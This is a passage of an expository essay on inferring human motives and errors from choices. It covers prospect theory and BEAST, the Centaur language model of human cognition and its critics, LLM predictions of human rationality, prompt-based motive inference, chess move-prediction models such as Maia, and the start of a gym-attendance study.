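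BEAST and prospect theory explain the certainty effect differently. Prospect theory gives extra weight to certainty, which could reflect a real preference for being sure. In BEAST, the effect arises because people imagine a few outcomes in a biased way, which looks more like a shortcut they might regret. Someone deciding whether to correct the choice or respect it would need to know which explanation is right, but the choice rates in Kahneman and Tversky's two questions are compatible with both.

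Plonsky and colleagues note that seeing the results of past plays strongly affects people's choices even when the problem has already stated all the odds. A person who understood and believed the description would learn nothing new from these results, and their desire for money is unlikely to change over 25 choices. The shift therefore suggests a change in people's beliefs or in how they work out an answer, and it is evidence against explaining all their behaviour by a fixed taste for risk.

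The mixture of theories raises a different difficulty, because its utility curve is steep for losses in some choice problems and symmetric in others, depending on which gambles are on offer. People's dislike of losing a given sum may change with the alternatives, but the shift could equally come from how they compare options. It is also unclear whose wants the curve would describe, because Peterson and colleagues fitted it to the choices of a crowd. If 60% of people choose a gamble, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or two groups may have firm, opposite preferences. When the researchers adjusted the mixture to individuals, it still predicted slightly better than prospect theory, with a mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063. But even a curve for one person could reflect either what that person wants or how they compare options.

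The person who values a coin toss for 10 dollars at 3 dollars may hate the thought of ending up with nothing, may suspect that the coin is unfair, or may have misjudged what the toss pays on average. The same curve fits all three explanations. An experimenter could begin to tell them apart by letting the person bring their own coin, which should raise the price they put on the toss only if suspicion was the reason. The experimenter could then print the average payoff of 5 dollars next to the gamble, which should raise the price only if the person had misjudged the average.

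## Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices

BEAST-GB predicts only choices between gambles, because its inputs are prizes and probabilities. In 2025 a team led from Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, published Centaur, a program that accepts almost any psychology experiment someone can describe in words (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment the team tried. Critics then found that it could still predict many of those choices with the description of the experiment deleted, so its accuracy doesn't reliably show what it has learned about people.

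### Experiments written out as text

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on a narrower collection of text called Psych-101, which covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Psych-101 includes the gambles from CPC18 and those Peterson's group analysed. In other experiments, people played slot machines with unknown odds, memorised digits, sorted objects into categories or planned several steps ahead.

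The researchers transcribed the experiments by hand. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions followed by a trial-by-trial record of what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one example, lottery N offers an 80% chance of 4 points and lottery U offers 3 points for certain, which is Kahneman and Tversky's first question with smaller prizes. The person pressed U, which the transcript shows between double angle brackets.

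During fine-tuning, only errors in predicting those bracketed keys counted, so Centaur learned to predict what people do rather than how experimenters phrase instructions. The researchers left Llama's own numbers unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, in about five days on a single graphics processor. That set still contains roughly 100 million numbers, or ten for every choice in the data, so overfitting was a serious risk.

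### Scoring the predictions

Binz and colleagues scored each model by the probability p it gave to the key the person actually pressed. Over n choices, the score is

score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Statisticians call this the average negative log-likelihood. Lower is better, and a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0. If someone makes two choices, a forecaster who gave each of them a 70% probability in advance scores 0.36. Another who gave 99% to the first and 10% to the second scores 1.16, because the logarithm makes confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving each of two options 50% every time scores 0.69. Guessing among more options scores worse, so it makes little sense to compare scores between experiments of different kinds.

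### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on new people in familiar experiments, training it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and testing it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and 14 specialised models, including a version of prospect theory and several models of how people learn from rewards. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

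Three harder tests used experiments that were missing from Psych-101. The first changed only the story of the "two-step task", in which a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and otherwise to the other planet. The participant then asks one of two aliens for treasure, and each alien's chance of having some drifts during the session. Psych-101 contained this version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The second test changed the structure of a task by offering three slot machines, where Psych-101 had only choices between two or among more than three. The last test covered logical reasoning, a domain the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101, with questions based on a law school entrance exam.

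| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The scores in the first row mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant made, while the specialised models gave about 57%. In the three-option test, guessing would score 1.10, so the specialised model was barely useful. The researchers had fitted it to a two-option task, which makes it a weak baseline, so Centaur's lead over Llama in that row is more informative. Centaur also scored better than Llama in six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although the difference in one of the six could be due to chance.

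The specialised models were also at a disadvantage in the first test. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to one person's choices and then test it on that person's later choices. Binz and colleagues instead gave each model the same settings for all participants, so it could not account for some being more cautious than others. Centaur could adjust to each participant because its input for every prediction included everything that person had done so far.

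### How much comes from the person's earlier choices

A person's earlier choices can make predictions much more accurate without revealing anything new about the gamble itself. Suppose 60% of people take a certain gamble and 40% refuse it. A forecaster who knows only the gamble can do no better than predict a 60% chance of acceptance every time, which scores 0.67, hardly better than a coin toss. But if the 40% are people who refuse every gamble, a forecaster who has watched each person make a few choices will be right almost every time.

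Binz and colleagues found an effect of this sort in two datasets, the gambles from Peterson's group and a set of choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. For each, they estimated a noise ceiling, a limit on how well any model could do given how inconsistent people's answers are. Centaur well exceeded this ceiling, which is possible because the standard calculation ignores patterns that run from one choice to the next. When Centaur had to predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the ceiling. On these gambles, its advantage over the older theories came from using the person's earlier choices.

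Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further by removing the task. They chose the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted best. In one of them, participants decide whether to plant trees that differ in how leafy and how branchy they are, and learn from the points they earn which kind grows best in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

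- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw, pressed and earned.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also did so with the misleading order, although a model that obeyed the order would have predicted J throughout. With only the keys, it beat them on two of the four tasks. Centaur still predicted significantly better with the full text in every comparison, so it made some use of the rest of the text. In an earlier test, which Liu and Ding cite, H. Xie and J.-Q. Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted much better than the specialised models.

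Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their first two conditions are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The planting record shows what each tree earned, so a person reading it could work out the task without instructions. The order to answer J is a poor test of comprehension because Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices. The participant in the record did not always press J, so a sensible person making the same prediction would also have ignored the order.

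The results from the condition with only the key presses are harder to explain away. The key presses don't show the trees or the points, so predictions can rely only on habits, such as how often the person repeats a key or switches. On two tasks, those habits predicted the next choice better than a psychological model that was given the full details of the task.

### Predicting a choice and producing one

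Predictions based on habit can be very accurate. Imagine someone choosing between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays more often at first, but the odds are swapped halfway through. The person plays left 55 times, notices the change, and plays right for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. It misses only the switch, the one choice that shows whether the person was paying attention to the rewards. If the same rule played the game itself, it would keep playing left even after the odds changed.

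Namazova and colleagues, a team from Sebastian Musslick's group at Osnabrück University and its collaborators, tested Centaur in two ways. They first had it predict the next choice from a real participant's history. They then had it play whole sessions, given only its own earlier choices and their results.

The first task was a game like the one above, with payout chances of 80% and 20% that swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple simulated learner in this game better than Llama did. When Centaur played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept pressing the same key to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama played more like a learner. The result shows that a model can be better at predicting a learner's choices and still play less like one. It doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human players, because the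 task used no human choices.

Human data were available for the second task, which Centaur had trained on. Participants choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. With six, people are more willing to try the machine they know less about, since they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played on its own, the number of choices left did not affect its play the way it affects people's.

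Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of test on this task and reported success. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points per choice when it played alone, against 52.8 for people, and it showed a similar tendency to explore the less familiar machine. But the two groups measured different things, since a player can earn a normal number of points and explore a normal amount overall without exploring more when more choices remain. That may account for some of the conflict, but nobody has yet reconciled the two analyses directly.

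Namazova and colleagues' third task was a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur did worse than a specialised model both at predicting people's choices and at doing the task itself. It kept using rules that had stopped working and abandoned correct ones, both far more often than people do.

How much this matters depends on whether there is a real person to observe. A learning app that predicts a student's next answer has the student's earlier answers and will soon receive another. If habit predicts that answer well, the app loses nothing by relying on habit. Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting anyone, for example to see which design would produce the largest effect. In that case there are no earlier choices by real participants to use. If the simulated participants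 don't react to the feature the experimenter varies, the trial run could lead the experimenter to drop a design that would have worked.

### An accurate model without a theory

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but ask what psychologists can learn from it. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* presented Centaur as a rare combination of transparent explanation and reliable prediction. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) reject the claim of transparent explanation. They argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking, and that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make it behave in wildly implausible ways.

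The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that, among the limits examined, Centaur's short-term memory and speed differ considerably from people's. The difference in memory follows from the design, because a person has to hold a list of digits in mind, whereas Centaur has the whole session available as text. It can learn from examples of people forgetting, but nothing in its design forces it to forget in an experiment unlike those examples.

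People are known to take longer over choices they are less sure about. Binz and colleagues therefore measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options, and this accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. This result predicts people's response times and doesn't measure Centaur's own, which depend on the hardware. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that the result mostly restates how well Centaur predicts choices, since the spread is calculated from the same probabilities.

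Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur's underlying problem is that it could fit almost any regular behaviour, human or not. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that grow clearer the longer they are left alone. But if Centaur were trained on records of creatures whose memories worked that way, it would presumably learn to predict them too. This is a more extreme version of the concern that the restrictiveness measure raised about prospect theory. Orr and colleagues therefore describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

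They also note that the participants and the program did different experiments. In a go/no-go task, for instance, people must quickly press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Centaur receives a written account with no time pressure, and Binz and colleagues had not tried the written version on people. This difference matters a great deal for any claim that the program and the people solve the same problem, though it matters little for predicting the original experiment.

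Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether Centaur's special training was needed. They gave five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file describing how rewards worked in the two-step task, and asked them to make 300 decisions that people had also made. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where lower is better, close to the 0.51 that Centaur had achieved with the magic carpets. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because they had to estimate probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times. In one of their own checks, they removed the current trial's reward information from the file, and the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69. Random guessing scores 0.69. The models' success had depended heavily on that information, so it does not show that a general language model can replace training on human choices.

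None of these critics disputes that a program can help people find explanations that it does not itself contain. Binz and colleagues give the example of an older experiment in which people chose the better of two products using ratings from four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of the participants' strategy. The model's output described people as picking the product with more positive ratings and using the best expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule had a misfit of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, on a scale that penalises extra settings.

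The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Suppose experts 1 and 4 approve of product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 approve of product B. Counting approvals favours B by 3 to 2. A rule that gives the experts weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. The researchers replaced the original rule with a weighted average of these two, which favours A here whenever the second rule has more than 80% of the weight. The new rule is easy to understand, and its misfit of 71.7 was as good as Centaur's.

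They recovered a planner. The instructions had already set the participants' goal, so the example does not show that Centaur can help to find out what people want. Centaur is designed only to predict, but Llama was trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and some of what it learned may influence Centaur's predictions. Binz and colleagues propose looking for this knowledge with tools that pick out meaningful patterns in a network's internal activity.

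The team's published claims are also more modest than some of the criticism implies. Orr and colleagues observe that the team called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in a 2024 draft, but in the final paper left turning it into a theory to future research. Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that outside researchers needed to validate the model, and the team released it freely for that purpose. The team also planned to quadruple the training data and include more people from outside educated, industrialised Western countries. This would help broaden the narrow range of participants, but it would not answer the objection that the model lacks human limits.

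### Language models that expect people to be rational

Language models that have not been trained on records of choices make a different mistake, which is to overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five of them to predict what people would choose in the 9,831 gambling problems that Peterson's group had analysed. When told to reason step by step, the models mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule (1 would be perfect agreement), while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61.

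GPT-4o's predictions of the share of people choosing a gamble were typically off by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 11 for networks trained on choices like these. Much of the gap arises because GPT-4o gave one firm answer per problem even when people were divided. When it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, it gave less rational answers that were closer to what the humans had chosen.

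Liu and colleagues use "rational" narrowly, to mean choosing the option with the highest average payoff. Unlike expected utility, this standard does not allow for a dislike of risk, so part of what the models missed was ordinary caution rather than error.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause, since authors and editors remove errors of reasoning before they publish. People also make the same assumption as the models. In a second experiment, GPT-4o and human observers inferred which objects a person liked from that person's choices among sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones, and both were based on the assumption that the person had chosen sensibly. The models had apparently learned how people expect one another to behave rather than how they actually behave.

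The five models date from 2024, and later ones may have different biases. Of the five, the more capable models generally favoured the higher average payoff more strongly, so greater ability alone seems unlikely to remove the tendency. Changing the instructions may remove it more easily, because a language model will play a reckless or generous character on request. Some researchers have used that flexibility to study motives.

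### Motives inferred from prompts

Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, had a language model play classic economic games, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide some money with another person who has no say. They varied the prompt, the written instructions describing what sort of player the model is, until its play covered the full range of human behaviour. They then treated the prompt that produced a given choice as a clue to why people make that choice. To make the model keep all the money, for example, they told it it was "a purely self-interested player".

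The method is meant to avoid relying on people's own accounts of their motives. Mei told Hindi (2025), in *Can AI explain human behavior?*, that people often explain their decisions poorly and sometimes make up stories that sound good. A language model can play the same game under thousands of different prompts, which no human participant could. The resulting prompts also group the games sensibly. According to MobLab's summary under the same title, a game about investing with a stranger was grouped near one about collecting boxes that may hide a bomb, since both involve risk. MobLab runs the classroom games that supplied the data, and its chief executive is one of the researchers.

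But a prompt that reproduces a choice may not describe the motive behind it. Suppose a student gives away half the money. A model might do the same if told that it is generous, that it believes in equal shares, or that it worries about what its classmates will think. The student may have had none of these reasons. Xie and colleagues describe their work only as a first step towards deciphering motives.

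Looking at one person across several games narrows down their possible motives. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject an offer, in which case neither player gets anything. A purely generous student would accept a low offer, while one who insists on equal shares might reject it. Most of the same team took this approach in a larger study, *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026). They reduced each prompt to a few scores, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and looked for the single set of scores that best matched everything a person had done.

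The data came from 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles in such games. With no trait scores in the prompt, the model's choices typically differed from a person's by 29% of the available range. Adding the score for one well-chosen trait reduced the difference to 13%, and the improvement levelled off after three traits. For 448 people, about a quarter of the total, no set of scores brought the model's choices within 10%.

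With 3,125 possible combinations of five traits and only a handful of choices per person, some combinations would fit by luck. Jackson and colleagues therefore hid one game at a time, chose each person's scores from the other games, and predicted the hidden choice. Their errors were 11% larger than those of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the hidden game. Using a randomly picked person's choice as the prediction gave errors 43% larger. The 11% somewhat understates the gap, because for each game they reported the number of traits that worked best. Even so, the scores did more than describe past choices, since they carried over to games that weren't used to choose them.

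That makes the scores useful for prediction, and it is some evidence that they track something stable about a person, but it does not establish that the trait names describe it correctly. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not show that a model has captured people's motives, and they avoid reading the trait names literally. The names still made a difference, since traits from economics fitted better than either standard personality traits or traits with no theory behind them. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, also linked the economic traits to choices in much the same way as the main study's model.

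Agreement among language models is weaker support than it looks, because they all learned from what people write. Models associate "altruism" with giving money away because writers have connected the two, and writers mostly describe other people from the outside. Liu and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with this, since GPT-4o inferred almost exactly what human onlookers inferred. A prompt found by this method may therefore name the motive that an observer would assume. If observers tend to mistake a fear of looking mean for generosity, the prompt will name generosity too.

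## Chess players' mistakes: errors when the goal is known

A chess player almost certainly wants to win, whereas a student who gives away half the money in a dictator game could have any of several motives. Chess programs, called engines, are also now far stronger than any human, so researchers can use them to judge each move. An engine can estimate a player's chance of winning before and after a move, and researchers commonly call the move a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least ten percentage points.

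The records are also unusually complete. Lichess, a free chess website, has stored more than a billion games, including every move, the time it took and both players' ratings (numbers that rise with wins and fall with losses). Because the goal is known, researchers can concentrate on the planner, studying how people who want to win end up playing losing moves.

### Predicting moves at each level

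Chess sites have long made engines beatable by limiting how many moves ahead they search. If human errors came only from not looking far enough ahead, an engine weakened this way should make similar errors. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this with 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each limited to a different depth. The versions matched the human's move between 33% and 41% of the time. Those that searched deepest gave the best predictions for players of almost every level, including weak ones. Leela, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves, and no version of it was clearly better at predicting one level of player than another.

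The team then built Maia, which has the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games to predict the next human move, good or bad. The team trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a narrow band of ratings. These versions correctly predicted between 46% and 53% of the moves in new games, and each did best on players close to its own band. Letting Maia search ahead before answering lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

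A separate network predicted whether a player's next move would be a blunder. Given the position, the ratings, the clocks and an engine's score, it was right 71.7% of the time. Half the test moves were blunders, so guessing would have scored 50%. Blunders are rarer in real games, which makes the network's blunder predictions less reliable. If one move in ten were a blunder, and the network were equally accurate on blunders and other moves, only about 22% of its blunder predictions would be correct.

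Groups of players were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had come up more than ten times, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players who reached them had blundered. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping the players averaged out some of the noise.

### Maia's successors

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original Maia's nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Maia-3 is now the most accurate predictor of human moves. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games, and it matched 57.1% of the players' moves. On the same positions, a rival program called Allie matched 55.9%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model, matched 53.7%. *Matilda* (2026), a paper by another chess program's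 developers, also ranks Maia-3 as the most accurate.

A score of 57% is better than it sounds. Players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, so even a perfect forecaster who has to name a single move will often be wrong. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy measure for ignoring this variation.

Much of the recent progress in predicting players' moves comes from using information about earlier play. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when Maia-3 also received the previous seven positions, and that going back further brought no significant gain. *Otter* (2026) reports 47.6% accuracy for a network that sees only the current position and 55.2% for the full program, which also uses the game's history and timing. Players form plans and stick to them, so earlier moves give clues to what they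 are trying to do, even though in principle the best move hardly ever depends on how the position arose. A model still has to guess a player's plan, although the overall goal in chess is known.

Adapting a model to an individual player also improves its predictions. According to *Matilda*, an earlier method of adapting Maia to one person needed at least 5,000 of that person's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a program that starts from similar players and gains about 1.9 percentage points from 20 games.

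### Copying a blunder without its cause

Maia-2 can reproduce a beginner's blunder, but not necessarily for the beginner's reasons. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one, to find out whether the low setting removes chess knowledge from the network or changes how the network uses it.

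Researchers trained a probe for each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from Maia-2's internal activity whether the concept is present on the board. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the lowest rating setting and the highest. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner who overlooks a threat, the threat is usually still represented inside the network.

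A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also retrained the network's last layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move, and left the earlier layers unchanged. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The earlier layers already contained the information needed for a good move, but the original last layer had not turned it into a good move.

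A tutor can rely on Maia-2 to predict which moves a pupil will get wrong. But a tutor who studied the network to find out why might conclude that the pupil had noticed the threat and played the move anyway, when a real beginner may not have seen it.

### Inferring how far a player thought

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, build a cause of error into the model. They assume that a player is running a sensible planning process and stops too early. The amount of computation before the stop is the player's budget, and it is "latent" because nobody observes it. The method has three steps:

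1. Choose a planning algorithm that has an answer ready whenever it stops and tends to improve that answer the longer it runs.
2. Run it on each recorded position, noting how likely it would be to choose each move after each amount of computation.
3. Find the mix of budgets that makes the moves a group of players actually made most probable.

If b stands for a budget, the model's prediction for a group of players is

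P(move) = the sum over all budgets b of P(b) × P(move if the algorithm stops at b)

Suppose capturing a pawn looks good at first but loses the queen a few moves later. The algorithm captures the pawn 90% of the time if it stops early and 10% of the time if it keeps running. If 70% of a group of players capture it, the model infers that 75% of them stopped early, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

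Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption of random error, could also fit that one position, but the two accounts make different predictions when traps differ in depth. As Jacob and colleagues point out, the chance of an error in a Boltzmann model depends on how much worse the move is, regardless of how hard that is to work out. If two traps each cost a queen, but one is visible two moves ahead and the other only after eight, the Boltzmann model predicts that equally many players will fall for each. A model with limited budgets predicts that more will fall for the deeper one.

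They tried the method on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents walked through a maze towards exits of different value. In the second, pairs of people played a game in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person would interpret a word. The third task was chess, where the budget was the number of positions the algorithm examined. The table shows the share of correct predictions for various groupings of the players.

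| Task | Latent budget | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, grouped by players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Chess, grouped by time allowed | 44.2% | 43.6% |

The maze result is the most striking but the least informative about people. The researchers generated the agents' behaviour with the same planning process that the model assumes, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true. In the colour game, the model and its rival performed about equally well. The rival in both tasks was a Boltzmann model, which treats mistakes as random. In chess, the rival was a different search model, which varied how closely the search kept to its first guesses but not its length, so the chess figures don't compare limited computation with random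 error.

The lead in chess is about 50 or 60 moves in a test of 12,040. Most of the accuracy came from imitation, because the search took its first guesses from a network trained, like Maia, on human games. That network alone was 42.1% accurate, and adding a search of the same fixed length for every player raised this to 43.6%. The imitation may also explain why search helped here when weakened versions of Stockfish had predicted people so badly. Human players seem to stop early in a search that begins with human hunches, which is quite different from stopping Stockfish's search early.

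In the colour game, the inferred budgets suggest that the weakest pairs used words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about how the listener would interpret them, but only when the colours were hardest to tell apart. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The link with the opponent's rating may add little, because chess sites tend to pair players of similar strength.

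### What happens when thinking time changes

Suppose a school chess league doubles the time allowed for each game. The original Maia cannot be used to forecast the effect, because it predicts moves from positions alone and its training left out moves made in a hurry. The budget model implies that the players, who still want to win, will search further, so they should avoid traps just beyond their old budget but still fall into much deeper ones.

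Jacob and colleagues estimated a separate computation budget for each speed of game, using moves played at that speed, and found that slower games had larger budgets. This agrees with the theory, but they fitted each budget to the behaviour it was meant to explain and did not test whether it could predict play at another speed. The people who choose slow games may also differ from those who choose fast ones. A direct test would be to estimate budgets from a group's three-minute games, adjust them for the longer time limit using a rule fixed in advance, and predict the same people's moves in ten-minute games.

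Good evidence supports the idea that limited thinking causes some errors. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which both experts and novices played better moves when they had more time. These studies don't show that this model correctly predicts how many errors players make or what kind.

An imitator can also learn about time. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, whose predictions of how long a player will think had a correlation of 0.70 with the real times. A program trained on games at many speeds could learn how moves change with the clock without any theory of why. If the budget model has an advantage, it should appear at speeds missing from the game records.

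### Mistakes as a good use of limited thought

Even if we infer that a player stopped thinking early, stopping may not have been a mistake. Resource rationality, the approach Ho and Griffiths describe, takes the effort of thinking into account and suggests that stopping early often isn't a mistake. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the fullest statement of the idea in *Resource-rational analysis* and apply it to mental shortcuts. Of the shortcuts a brain could carry out, the resource-rational one is the best after subtracting the effort it takes.

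A chess player with a minute left might find a better move by thinking for another 20 seconds. If the better move would raise the chance of winning by five percentage points but the lost time would lower it by eight, the player should move now. Players don't have to calculate this during the game. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution and learning have mostly solved the problem, leaving people with simple rules that work well on average.

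They use the idea to reinterpret many biases. People who think about only a few possible outcomes tend to dwell on the most extreme ones, so they fear flying and buy lottery tickets. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, since extreme outcomes matter most. Shoppers who don't cut back as their bank balance falls may be saving themselves the effort of watching it.

The worry is that an analyst could justify almost any move by assuming that thinking takes enough effort. If a player with ten minutes left misses an immediate checkmate, the analyst could still call the move optimal by assuming that looking for the checkmate would have taken more effort than the win was worth. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), a paper sympathetic to the approach, shows how easily this can happen. It models people as choosing a simple machine to make decisions for them, and notes that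 a modeller can make a machine of a particular size the best choice just by setting a suitable penalty for size. It adds that experiments could presumably test the penalty.

The method that Lieder and Griffiths recommend adds to the worry. In its last step, researchers whose predictions fail revise their assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and try again, until the assumptions are realistic enough. Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource rationality is a "methodological device" for generating precise hypotheses, and that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but if researchers may adjust these assumptions until the model fits, a good fit is not evidence that people use their minds well. The approach can also show where people fall short of resource rationality. In one analysis they cite, people making simple visual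 judgements gathered more evidence than was worth their time.

Chess allows a stricter test, because researchers can measure, without looking at how long people think, what players lose by using time. Russek and colleagues ran such a test on over 12 million Lichess games. They used Stockfish to estimate how much thinking could help in each position, by comparing the move it selects after a minimal search with the best move found by deep search. Players thought longer in positions where thinking could help more. In ten-minute games they took about 6.7 seconds more when thinking could add 40 percentage points to their chance of winning than when it could add nothing. The pattern was somewhat stronger among better players.

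For the cost, the researchers counted how often players went on to win from positions of equal strength with different amounts of time left. Write V(T, U) for the share of games won with T seconds left and a position of strength U. Spending t seconds to improve the position by g is worthwhile only if

V(T − t, U + g) ≥ V(T, U)

This rule implies that players should think longer when more is at stake, but that each further increase in the stakes should add less time. Players' real thinking times followed this pattern. The researchers calculated the curve of worthwhile times entirely from win rates, so they couldn't adjust it to match the players' behaviour. However, they did have to assume how fast people compute to convert the curve into average thinking times.

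Some of the rule's other predictions were wrong. Under the rule, players should speed up steadily as their clock runs down, but they were slowest with a moderate amount of time left. Russek and colleagues suggest that this is because players know their opening moves in advance. Players also thought longer in slower games even when the time left and the position were equivalent, which the rule does not predict. A theory with freely chosen costs could have been made to fit both results.

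### What the known goal contributes

Because the reward function in chess is known, researchers can call a move an error without asking the player, measure how bad it was, and compare explanations for it. The task is much harder when the goal is also unknown, as in the maze, where the model recovered the simulated agents' budgets almost perfectly but predicted fewer than half of their steps. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit, although the agents also moved partly at random.

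Even in chess, researchers only assume that they know a player's goal. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games because players in those games often care more about the clock than about good moves. If a grandmother lets her grandson take her queen, an engine would score the move as a blunder, even though she made it on purpose.

Outside games, it is often unclear whether a choice was a mistake or reflected what the person wanted. Someone who takes the first phone contract on a list, when a cheaper one is further down, may have stopped reading too soon, or may have seen the cheaper one and not cared about saving five pounds a month. A model of a person who searches little but strongly wants to save money can predict the same choice as a model of a person who searches thoroughly but cares little about saving. A chess engine can determine which move was better because the rules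 define winning, but no rule sets how much five pounds should matter to the person choosing a phone contract.

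## Gym members who pay and do not go: how behavioural economics separates motive from pattern

Gym memberships pose the same problem as phone contracts. Someone who pays a monthly fee and seldom exercises may have misjudged how often they would go, or may not mind paying for the freedom to drop in. The contract alone is consistent with both explanations. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses records from three health clubs in New England that cover both the contracts and the daily attendance of 7,752 members over about three years.

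At the two larger clubs, a monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed itself until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Anyone could also buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Many employers subsidised memberships, so the main analysis covers 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 a month for 4.36 visits, or about $17 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits. Those who joined early in the study spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than they would have spent on passes.

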